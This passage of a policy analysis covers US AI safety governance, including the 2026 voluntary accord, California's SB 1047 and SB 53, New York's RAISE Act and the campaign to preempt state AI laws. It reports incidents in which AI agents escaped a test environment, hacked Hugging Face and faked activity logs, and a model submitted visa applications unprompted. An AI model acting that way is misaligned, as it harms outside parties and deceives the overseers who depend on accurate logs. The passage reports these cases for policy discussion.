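The FTC judged privacy policies by its own standard, which the industry did not control. The government's nearest equivalent for AI safety is the June framework, which the public cannot read. While the plan was under discussion, Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objected that a review group designed jointly with the companies under review would not be independent. Academics and non-profits have done most of the public scoring of companies' safety commitments, and they see only what the companies publish.

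Auditors' reliance on fees from the companies they assess may be a bigger problem now than it was for TRUSTe, which had so many licensees that it could afford to lose almost any one of them. Six companies signed the accord, so a specialist auditor that offended one would lose a large part of its market.

The penalties for breaking commitments differ less from those of the 1990s than they appear to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. The sanction that mattered in the 1990s was an FTC case for misleading customers, and the same law could apply to a false statement about an AI safety audit. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, helps lead the task force, but it is untested whether he would bring such a case against companies that volunteered. The task force has at least responded to incidents. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026),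 its first action followed a report that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. It then told laboratories to report rogue behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The privacy companies acted because they faced the threat of a law, and their organisations declined when that threat went away. On the morning of the accord, Trump promised never to stifle AI, and Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) describes preventing too much regulation as part of the task force's purpose. The pressure on AI companies comes from outside the White House, as California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI and Democrats won Congress in November. The signers themselves wrote that "it may make sense to codify these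 steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

### The case for and against voluntary rules

Speed is the simplest argument for voluntary rules. The accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, while the European Union took more than three years to bring its AI law from proposal into force. Companies also know their models better than any regulator does. BBB National Programs, which descends from the organisation behind the BBBOnLine privacy seal, accepts that technology moves faster than legislation. But in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, it distinguishes voluntary review from self-regulation that holds companies to account. It has an interest in this distinction because it runs self-regulatory programmes, but the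 history of the privacy seals supports the distinction.

Voluntary rules can also become law. California's statute requires large developers to publish safety frameworks of the kind they first promised in Seoul, and legislators could draw on existing documents. Supporters see this as an advantage of voluntary promises, but some experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about voluntary rules becoming law.

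However, companies keep the promises selectively, and the ones outsiders cannot observe, such as securing model weights, are the hardest to enforce through publicity. Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the accord's signers were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. External testing, for example, was in the 2023 commitments, so a company that promised it again in the accord has not necessarily done anything new.

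It is harder to establish whether the promises delayed legislation. In 1999 the FTC cited the internet industry's progress on privacy as a reason not to ask for a law. The 2023 commitments did not stop Biden from ordering developers of the largest models, three months later, to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The accord looks more like a substitute for a law. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who also signed it, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But Trump opposed new safety rules before Zuckerberg circulated his draft, so the accord may have given him a better answer to critics without changing his position.

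## California's and New York's bills on frontier AI, 2024 to 2025

On February 7, 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It proposed requiring AI companies to make promises similar to those they made voluntarily in Seoul three months later. Most of the arguments that both sides have since used about AI safety laws came from the dispute over the bill.

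### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning, or further training, a covered model at a cost of more than $10 million. When legislators voted in August 2024, no publicly known model had been trained with 10^26 operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest model that anyone could download, had taken less than 40 percent of that many.

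The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) centred on "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or harm of similar gravity. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

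Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model had to identify their customers.

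The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations, in addition to any damages. Developers had to take "reasonable care", and a court could consider whether a company's safety protocol was worse than its rivals'.

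### The two coalitions

The opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Three trade associations (TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association) and the state chamber of commerce, CalChamber, also opposed the bill. So did some prominent academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. One was Zoe Lofgren, who had spoken for the Cox-Wyden amendment in 1995.

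Three advocacy groups sponsored California's SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Other supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than 100 current and former AI company employees, and Elon Musk, whose AI company the bill could have covered.

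Anthropic's position was between the two. In July it asked for changes, including an end to penalties before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of them in August, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The changes followed Anthropic's letter and several matched its requests, which is fairly strong evidence that the company influenced the text.

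Opponents relied on two frames. One was "Little Tech", Andreessen Horowitz's name for start-ups, which the firm presented as victims of government policy in a July 2024 manifesto. This made a rule about AI developers sound like a burden on very small companies. The firm had a stake in the argument because it invests in start-ups, including the French developer Mistral.

The second frame was "regulate use, not development". Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor. On this view, laws against fraud and hacking seem sufficient, and testing a model before release seems misplaced. Supporters of the bills replied that some harms would be too large to punish afterwards, and that only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it.

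### What opponents claimed

In a June 2024 letter, Y Combinator and a group of start-up founders warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The June draft required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, a felony in California. But perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so a developer who honestly misjudged a risk would not have committed it. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, and the bill that passed required a statement signed by a senior executive and carried no criminal penalty. The warning therefore exaggerated the June draft's criminal risk and did not apply to the final bill.

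Others warned that the bill would ban open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They mainly cited the shutdown requirement, since a company cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled. It also reserved a seat on a new state board for someone from the open-source community.

A more serious objection was that developers would also have had to take reasonable care over modified versions of their models, unless the modification was expensive enough to make someone else the developer. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot stop others from removing its safeguards. The bill would not have banned any open model that existed in 2024, but it could have stopped a company from releasing a much more capable one, and this was partly its purpose.

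The claim that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups fits the bill's text worst. A company that built an app on someone else's model would have had no duties, and a company that trained its own would have had none until it spent $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the dollar amount. Start-ups might still have suffered indirectly if large companies had stopped releasing models that start-ups relied on. In 2025 CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association made nearly the opposite complaint about Wiener's next bill, objecting that it left out small developers with dangerous models. They said this was consistent with their position on SB 1047.

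OpenAI warned in August 2024 that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its head office. The veto meant nobody could test the warning directly. Musk announced that summer that he was moving two companies to Texas, but he blamed a California law about schools and gender identity, and he supported SB 1047.

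### What supporters claimed

ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments large companies had already made. In Washington and Seoul, companies had promised to do testing and publish safety frameworks, but they had not agreed to yearly audits, checks on cloud customers or lawsuits by the attorney general. They had also chosen their own thresholds in Seoul, while the bill would have let a court decide whether a company had been careful enough.

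Supporters also said dangerous failures were close enough to justify acting early, while many opponents called the risks hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harm was far below the bill's $500 million standard, but it was the kind of autonomous attack supporters had described.

Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047." He has a good case that the bill would have required the developer to report it. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The duty to report also applied during testing. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack.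 The required risk assessment would not have helped, because it did not apply to models that a developer was only training or evaluating. The general duties to secure a model and take reasonable care did apply to such models. All of these duties would have applied only if the model exceeded the bill's size thresholds.

The attack also exposes a weakness in the frame "regulate use, not development". It happened during a developer's own testing, so rules about what customers do with a model would not have covered it. A defender of the frame could reply that hacking is already illegal and that testing is itself a use, but then much of development would count as use too.

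### The polls

Both sides produced polls of Californians with very different results. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, and CalChamber each described the bill in the question:

| Pollster | How the question described the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, July 2024 | Companies must run safety tests, and are liable for catastrophic harm if they did not take precautions | 59% | 20% |
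| CalChamber, summer 2024 | A new state agency decides how companies develop AI, small start-ups may pay tens of millions in fines, and companies may leave the state | 28% | 46% |

Two more polls by the institute in August put support at 65 and 70 percent. The 31-point gap between the polls in the table probably reflects the wording more than any difference in who answered, since few people would have known about the bill beforehand. CalChamber's wording was the more misleading of the two. The institute described the main requirements accurately but left out the costs, while CalChamber's claim about small start-ups contradicted the bill's $100 million threshold. The results show that Californians liked the idea of safety testing and disliked losing jobs to other states, but they are weak evidence of how people would have voted after hearing both sides.

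### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His main reason was that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Newsom (2024) also objected that it applied strict standards to large systems even for basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

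The first objection, that the bill spared small developers, contradicts the Little Tech frame. The second resembles the opponents' argument about regulating use. Newsom also rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve and that a state should not regulate it. Wiener complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

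The coalition opposing SB 1047 failed to stop it in either chamber, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The coalition's campaign probably influenced him, since a governor seldom vetoes a prominent bill that his own party passed so easily. It is less clear which argument persuaded him. Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and said he took the responsibility to regulate them seriously. The bill's sponsors cited the same 32 companies in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) as a reason to regret the veto. CalChamber (2024) said the bill would have put the state's place as a global hub at "tremendous risk".

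### SB 53

Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In June 2025 they recommended a policy of "trust but verify", under which companies disclose how they manage risk and the government checks what they disclose. Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

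SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law sets no safety standard of its own and does not prohibit companies from releasing dangerous models.

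Lawmakers weakened the bill further in its last weeks. According to the California Legislature's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), they dropped the outside audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited several types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. The trade associations' letter supports this, since in it they thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements". They still opposed the bill unless he gave companies 60 days to correct violations and reduced what they called excessive fines for paperwork errors.

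Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without the reservations it had expressed a year earlier. It wrote that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by abandoning their safety programmes. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had worried about formalising existing practice, but Anthropic presented it as a benefit. Its point about rivals is reasonable, because a voluntary promise is easier to keep when competitors cannot drop theirs.

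OpenAI instead asked Newsom, in a letter, to have California accept compliance with federal or international frameworks in place of its own rules (Lehane, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

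### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. AI industry groups later spent heavily to keep Bores out of Congress. New York governors can sign a bill on the condition that legislators later amend it. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost all of the act's text with California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed it that December, after the sponsors had negotiated some of their provisions back in.

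| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
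| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change from computing costs to revenue helps companies that have raised a great deal of money but sell little. Route Fifty points out that it also leaves out some Chinese developers. But New York kept or added several provisions that California lacks, including a new office in its Department of Financial Services that will have broad power to write rules and that large developers will pay for. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm DWT, reports that Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and that they take effect on January 1, 2027. DWT warns that both states'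 laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws.

Bores said the result "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", contrary to what some in the industry had claimed. That is fair, although New York moved to California's level on most points. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). This weakens the argument OpenAI's Ben Rossen made in 2025 that state AI laws would not converge as privacy laws had. The three states now regulate frontier AI in much the same way, but they still differ on chatbots, hiring and faked images.

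### What has happened since

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project made the first accusation under the law. It said that OpenAI had released a coding model without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI denied breaking the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. In September the group again accused OpenAI, this time of releasing new models without risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Before 2026, a company that broke its safety framework mainly risked embarrassment, but now it can be fined. The FTC used companies' privacy policies in a similar way in the 1990s, and SB 53 gives companies the same incentive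 to promise little.

SB 53 did poorly on a harder test, the Hugging Face hack, which state officials said fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but the law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if the deception also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's amended act uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline might not apply to a similar attack. The public learned about the hack because OpenAI disclosed it.

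In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might partly be meant to create an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI also had to repair its reputation after the hack, so its motives are hard to separate. It later supported four more California bills, including one to set standards for AI auditors (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

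Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI over the hack on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If true, this is a serious problem for a law that depends on companies to describe their own risks. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out.

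Employees could also provide information, but Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments left too few of them protected. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, defends SB 53 as a first step that gives lawmakers evidence for later rules. It also recommends better ways to evaluate models and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government.

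Wiener will be able to make that case in Washington. In November 2026 he won Nancy Pelosi's House seat, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047.

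## The 1998 internet tax moratorium and the campaign against state AI laws

While legislators in California and New York were writing rules for frontier AI, opponents looked for a way to block such rules in all fifty states at once. Their model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred certain state and local taxes on the internet for three years. Its sponsors were Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who had also written Section 230.

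### What the tax moratorium did

Cox and Wyden introduced the first version of the moratorium in 1997. They warned that some 30,000 state and local authorities could levy taxes, and that several might tax the same online sale. The Clinton administration was sympathetic, and its 1997 Framework opposed new taxes on internet commerce. Governors and mayors feared losing revenue as shopping moved online and fought the bill until the sponsors shortened the ban and let existing taxes continue. The Senate passed it 96 to 2, and Clinton signed it on October 21, 1998, as part of the spending law that also contained the children's privacy act.

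The Act barred states from taxing charges for internet access, such as the monthly fee a household paid to AOL, unless they were already doing so before October 1998. It also barred them from imposing "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. A multiple tax is one that two states charge on the same sale without giving credit for each other's tax. A discriminatory tax falls on an online purchase but not on the same purchase made in a shop or by post.

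States kept all their other taxes. A state that taxed books could also tax books bought online. Online shoppers often paid no tax because of a 1992 Supreme Court ruling about mail-order companies, though many thought the Act was the reason. The ruling held that a state could not make a seller collect sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. The Court overturned it in 2018, and states then began collecting from online sellers while the Act was still in force.

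Congress had presented the three years as time for study and set up a 19-member commission to recommend a permanent policy. The commission reported in 2000 but could not reach the two-thirds majority it needed for formal recommendations. Congress extended the ban anyway, restoring it after lapses of about five weeks in 2001 and thirteen months from November 2003. A 2007 law extended it for seven years, and short extensions in spending bills followed. In February 2016, Congress made the ban on access taxes permanent as part of a trade law. The seven states that still taxed internet access under the 1998 exemption had to stop by the end of June 2020.

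### From taxes to AI

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, suggested a similar pause on AI laws in a 2024 position paper and drew on the tax moratorium, according to the institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. He called it a "learning period". His version was relatively modest, as Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, explains in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025). It mainly targeted general AI regulators and state rules for AI models, such as California's SB 1047. He suggested states could still require companies to be open about how they used AI.

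In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a much broader version as part of the party's large tax and spending bill, alongside $500 million to modernise the Commerce Department's computer systems. Thierer said he had not written any of the text, but he praised it as "an ambitious approach".

The proposed moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category included any calculation based on statistics or data analysis that produced a score or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. Goodman thought it would cover a city's formula for deciding which buildings to inspect first. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that states could still have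 enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

The table compares the two measures with a narrower bill that two members of Congress drafted a year later:

| | Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | House text, May 2025 | Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Tax internet access, or tax online sales more heavily than others | Enforce most laws aimed at AI or automated decisions | Regulate the development of AI models |
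| First term | 3 years | 10 years | 3 years |
| State rules already in force | Existing access taxes continued | Blocked | Blocked |
| What states kept | Ordinary sales taxes | General laws, and laws that help AI spread | General laws, and laws on deploying and using AI |
| Federal rules in their place | None, but a commission to study the issue | None | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits |

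Goodman argued that the tax precedent did not fit because a tax is one well-defined kind of law, whereas AI appears in schools, courts and insurance. Internet sales often cross state lines, but a Tennessee law about AI products that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools has no obvious connection to interstate commerce. She also thought that three years was a plausible period for learning but ten was "virtually forever in AI time". The contrast in length is weaker in hindsight, because the three-year tax moratorium eventually became permanent. Perhaps a larger difference is that preventing states from enforcing AI laws would remove whatever protection those laws gave residents, while the tax moratorium cost states only revenue.

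Frazier and Thierer replied that people would still be protected, because states could use their general laws on consumer fraud, discrimination and defective products. California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under such laws, which partly supports that argument, because the moratorium would probably have allowed the suit. But the moratorium would have blocked SB 53, which imposes duties that apply before anyone sues.

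The two sides also disagreed about whether the AI moratorium was constitutional. Under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), Congress can regulate companies and override conflicting state laws, but it cannot order states not to legislate. Goodman's conclusion that the moratorium was almost certainly unlawful is too confident, because the Court in *Murphy* approved of a 1978 law that stopped states from regulating airline fares. The Court reasoned that the law gave airlines a federal right to operate free of such rules, and supporters of the moratorium could have argued that it gave AI companies a similar right.

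### Did the tax ban help the internet grow?

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had opposed SB 1047, made the fullest economic case for the precedent. CCIA's *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025) estimated what would have happened without the ban. CCIA started with a 2014 Phoenix Center estimate that state taxes raising broadband prices by 2.5 percent would eliminate about 5 million connections. It combined this figure with research on how internet access affects economic growth and concluded that the ban added about $48 billion to American output in 2014 and more than $8 billion to federal tax revenue.

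Every step in this chain is uncertain. The calculation assumes that states would have taxed broadband heavily enough to raise prices by that much nationwide. One of the growth studies covered rich countries from 1996 to 2007, when most households were getting broadband for the first time, so an extra connection probably mattered more then than in 2014. Direct evidence that taxes reduce broadband adoption is weaker. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office compared households in states that did and did not tax internet access and found no effect on adoption that was statistically significant at the usual level, although the result left room for a small one. Denmark charges 25 percent sales tax on internet subscriptions, yet for years it had more broadband lines per person than the United States.

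The tax moratorium probably made internet access slightly cheaper. CCIA also credited it with helping the United States become "the leading digital technology powerhouse", but CCIA's evidence does not come close to showing that.

### The Telecommunications Act as a precedent

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws also cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which included Section 230. The act barred states from preventing any company from offering telephone service, at a time when many states protected local monopolies. Frazier and Thierer write that in both this act and the tax moratorium, Congress "did not substitute a new tax or regulatory regime" for the state rules it removed.

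That is true of the tax moratorium but not of the 1996 Act. The Act required local telephone companies to connect their rivals' calls, lease them parts of their networks and sell them service at wholesale prices. The FCC's first set of rules on these duties ran to about 700 pages, and state regulators settled disputes between the companies. The Act's ban on state barriers also exempted even-handed state rules that protected consumers or public safety. A similar exemption in the 2025 House text would have preserved many of the AI laws that the text was meant to block.

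The broader argument that American internet companies succeeded because the government left them alone is at least partly right for online services. Nobody needed a licence to open a website, and Cox and Wyden wanted to keep it that way. But the light regulation of these services depended partly on heavy regulation of the telephone companies, whose lines most people used to reach them in the 1990s. The FCC had long required telephone companies to give data services fair access to their networks, and from 1983 it exempted online services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid. An American could spend all evening on AOL for the price of one local call, while most Europeans paid for their calls by the minute.

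The evidence since 1996 is mixed. Between 2003 and 2005 the FCC dropped most of the rules that made telephone companies share their broadband lines. In a 2010 review for the FCC, Harvard's Berkman Center found that countries that kept such rules generally had more competition and lower prices. American telephone and cable companies disputed this and argued that sharing rules discourage companies from building faster networks. Goodman thinks that not regulating internet companies, especially after smartphones spread, was probably bad for competition and innovation.

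The history therefore gives some support for not licensing new online services, but much less for barring states from acting while Congress does nothing, because Congress wrote detailed rules of its own in 1996.

### The Senate vote

The House passed the tax and spending bill, including the moratorium, on May 22, 2025. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the moratorium's real purpose was to limit state authority. Supporters answered that a uniform national market would grow faster and generate more federal tax revenue. CCIA's article about federal revenue, published six days before the Senate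 voted, fit this argument.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. States could still regulate AI, but those that did would lose funds. This made the provision easier to defend under the Byrd rule, but it also gave rural states a new reason to object, because they had the most to lose.

Opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the House text, and 260 state legislators signed another. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led 17 Republican governors in opposing the Senate version. Child safety groups, unions, musicians and AI safety organisations also campaigned against the moratorium. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for one, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that a ten-year ban was "far too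 blunt an instrument".

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had the most influence on the result. In 2024 her state had passed a law against using AI to imitate a performer's voice without permission, which mattered to Nashville's music industry. On June 29, 2025, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Critics pointed out that the exemptions would not protect a state law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so companies could challenge almost any of the exempted laws. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, saying the provision could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Cruz in the majority and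 only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

The margin overstates the opposition. Republicans held 53 seats and needed nearly all of them for the larger bill, which passed later that day only when the vice president broke a tie. Once the compromise had failed, supporters had little reason to defend a losing provision. The bargaining over the previous week is better evidence of which arguments worked, because each concession answered a specific objection about children, artists or the states' right to govern themselves. The patchwork frame described a cost to companies, while opponents of the provision could name a singer or a child whom an existing law protected, and Republican governors could defend laws they had signed.

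Thierer wrote after the vote that the defeat would hobble the country's "ability to compete internationally against determined adversaries", which mainly meant China. The moratorium's other main frame was that state rules would slow American companies while Chinese companies moved ahead. This turned an argument about compliance costs into one about national security. But China regulates AI too, and since 2023 it has required public chatbots to pass a government security assessment. The administration also undercut this frame. In the same week of December 2025 that Trump issued an order against state AI laws, he agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* criticised the decision for giving away one of America's biggest advantages.

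Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the China argument has "been debunked", because California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January and the state is still home to many of the world's top AI companies. That is a reasonable answer to predictions of a rapid exodus. But SB 53 is a mild law, and less than a year is too short to measure its effect on a race that also depends on chips, money and talent. The claim that fifty stricter laws would make the country lose its lead remains untested.

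### The defence bill and the executive order

According to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time hoping to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. This attempt did not have to satisfy the Byrd rule, but it needed Democratic votes in the Senate. According to Transformer's *Preemption isn’t looking any better second time round*, its chances were no better than in July, and it failed within weeks. Preemption divided Republicans more than any other technology issue, as Whittaker wrote in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, because Republican legislatures were also passing technology laws and their states' governors were defending them.

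Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, a condition similar to the one Cruz had tried to write into law.

A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, made this point within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order could only direct lawyers to challenge such laws in court, and their legal arguments were not strong. One was that a state AI law interferes with interstate commerce even if Congress has not legislated on the subject. In 2023 the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument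 against a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of that pork came from other states.

In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement also does not bind courts, which would decide for themselves whether a conflict existed.

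The order has come closest to succeeding in Colorado, which passed a law in 2024 on AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. But Polis had disliked the original law from the start and had supported the federal moratorium, and the legislature had already postponed the law once. The lawsuits may only have sped up a change the state was going to make anyway. Elsewhere the threat had little visible effect, and New York and Illinois went ahead with frontier AI laws in 2026.

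### Offering something in return

In 2026 supporters of preemption began offering other rules in exchange for it. On March 20 the White House published recommendations to Congress that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The document had no legal force, and Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026) advises companies to plan for state rules to continue. EPIC called the recommendations "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". By June the White House was reportedly offering to support child protection measures for social media and AI if Congress would preempt some state laws, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. This was a sensible concession, since concerns about children's safety had helped defeat the proposed moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier.

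The most serious offer came from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium. On June 4 they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main provisions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. A federally licensed outside body would check their compliance every six months, and violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years.

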